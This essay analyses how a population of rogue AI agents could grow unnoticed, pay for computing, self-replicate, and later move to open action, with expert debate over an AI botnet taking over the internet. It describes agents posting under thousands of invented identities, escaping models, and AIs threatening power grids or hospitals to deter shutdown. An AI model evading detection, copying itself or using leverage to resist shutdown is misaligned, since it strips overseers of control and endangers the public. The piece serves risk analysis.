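Even a million copies looks difficult to pay for. If each copy needed an eight-chip machine, at $2 per chip per hour, the million would cost $140 billion a year, more than six times all the losses reported to the FBI in 2025. If each needed only one chip, they would still cost $17.5 billion a year. In the scenario, states pay for part of the population, and many agents could share a machine, but such a large population would probably still be far too expensive to go unnoticed.

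Governments notice the imagined rogue AIs but find that they cannot eliminate them all without closing most data centres, so they concentrate on the most harmful. The AIs that make money mostly survive, partly because some countries welcome the extra labour and cloud companies profit from renting them computers. In one episode, a cloud company notices unusual activity on its machines and realises that a highly capable AI may be renting them. The company or one of its employees then copies the model and sells access to it instead of telling the authorities.

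This is more plausible than a single threshold for the entire population, and it resembles how governments have dealt with ransomware gangs. It also suggests that a population could grow openly for some time if most of its members were useful or merely annoying.

### Amodei's warning about a botnet

Others worry more about a sudden attack than quiet growth. Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that within six to twelve months, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). The damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, many times the roughly $10 billion that NotPetya caused.

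Amodei bases his argument on the Hugging Face breach. He thinks a more capable swarm with similar motives could have caused a catastrophe, though the breach is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt. He proposes slowing the improvement of AI models and commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to its employees'. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Sabin reported in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (2026) that several security specialists doubted the prediction. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify considered it nearly impossible to take over the entire internet, which consists of many separate networks using different technologies. Greg Notch of Expel, another security company, called the idea "far-fetched" and objected that people can invent endless plots if they don't have to explain the steps.

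Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, made a more specific objection. An ordinary botnet costs its owner almost nothing to run, but a swarm of AIs needs models and computing power, which Lee called "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". If the agents use a commercial model, its developer can monitor them and cut them off. If they use an open-weight model, somebody has to pay for the computers.

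John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that very few computers in the world could host the best current models. He would find the fear more realistic if there were evidence that such a model could copy itself onto other systems.

Some of that evidence now exists, at least for weaker models. In experiments, Palisade Research's agents copied themselves onto other machines. Researchers at the University of Toronto and other institutions have built a prototype worm that runs an open-weight model on the graphics chips of the computers it breaks into. Lee's constraint doesn't apply to such a worm, because somebody else pays for the computing. Thickstun's objection still holds for the best models, which would need data centres. The sceptics therefore have the better argument about whether the most capable models could take over the whole internet, but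 their case against a large botnet of small models is weaker.

A swarm could also do enormous damage without taking over the internet. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents could cause many billions of dollars in damage today, and that they would only need to compromise a few widely used software providers to affect the whole world. In 2024 a single security company accidentally released a faulty update that grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices in many countries.

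Damage like this would almost certainly take a rogue AI over the response threshold, so Amodei's botnet shows how quiet growth could end. A population whose members had access to widely used software might cause a worldwide outage by mistake.

The 2026 incidents also suggest that agents can go unrecognised without being especially discreet. OpenAI's agents left about 18,000 posts on the German wiki under more than 3,700 invented identities, and the public learned of the posts months later. According to Franzen, researchers also linked OpenAI's agents to hundreds of malicious packages that appeared in May on RubyGems, a site where programmers share software. The link became public only in September.

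### From quiet growth to open action

A rogue population that avoids attention can't do much. If it spends like a leading AI company, people will probably notice, and if it threatens a government, they certainly will. A population that sought lasting power would eventually have to act openly or gain influence lawfully.

Quiet growth could make a rogue population more likely to succeed if it later acted openly. By then, it might have spread to too many places for governments to remove it quickly. It might also have gained access to power grids or hospitals, which it could threaten to disrupt if officials moved against it. A government would then have to weigh the harm of a crackdown against the harm of giving in, as a ransomware victim does, but on a national scale.

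But the population would be taking its most dangerous step with very little practice. It could not test many of its plans without revealing them, and owners might have changed their passwords or repaired their systems by then. The defenders' models would also have improved. Any group that moved too early would alert everyone to the rest.

The population would also have to avoid salient incidents until it reached that step. In the earlier example, in which the number of groups doubled every year, it had only about a 5% chance of doing so for five years. If open action then had a 20% chance of success, the combined chance would be 1%. If each group were a tenth as likely to cause an incident, the chance of avoiding one for five years would be 73% and the combined chance about 15%. These figures are also invented, but they show that a population's restraint can matter as much as its chance of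 success once it acts openly.

The largest rogue population would not necessarily be the most dangerous. In *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, the million or more ordinary rogue AIs never come close to taking power. The main threat is Agent-4, a leading company's most advanced model, which escapes in October 2027 and starts to build a more capable successor. That successor eventually negotiates a settlement that grants it territory in space. By then, the ordinary rogue AIs have caused so many crises that the United States and China are more willing to cooperate, an effect that a quiet population would not have had.

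Lawful influence might carry less risk for the AIs. In the same scenario, several hundred thousand rogue AIs and a few million people campaign for AI rights, and 20% of people polled support giving AIs legal rights. A government would find it harder to shut down an AI that had customers, employees and voters on its side than one that had only stolen money. Some of those people might sincerely object to a shutdown, and others would lose income from it.

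Ball's proposed limits on houses and heavy machinery would restrict this kind of influence, though they would not prevent an agent from hiring people who owned them. But a population that grew lawfully would have to sign contracts, pay staff and perhaps register its members, so officials could watch it grow. They would have to decide how much property and influence to allow a population that had broken no laws.
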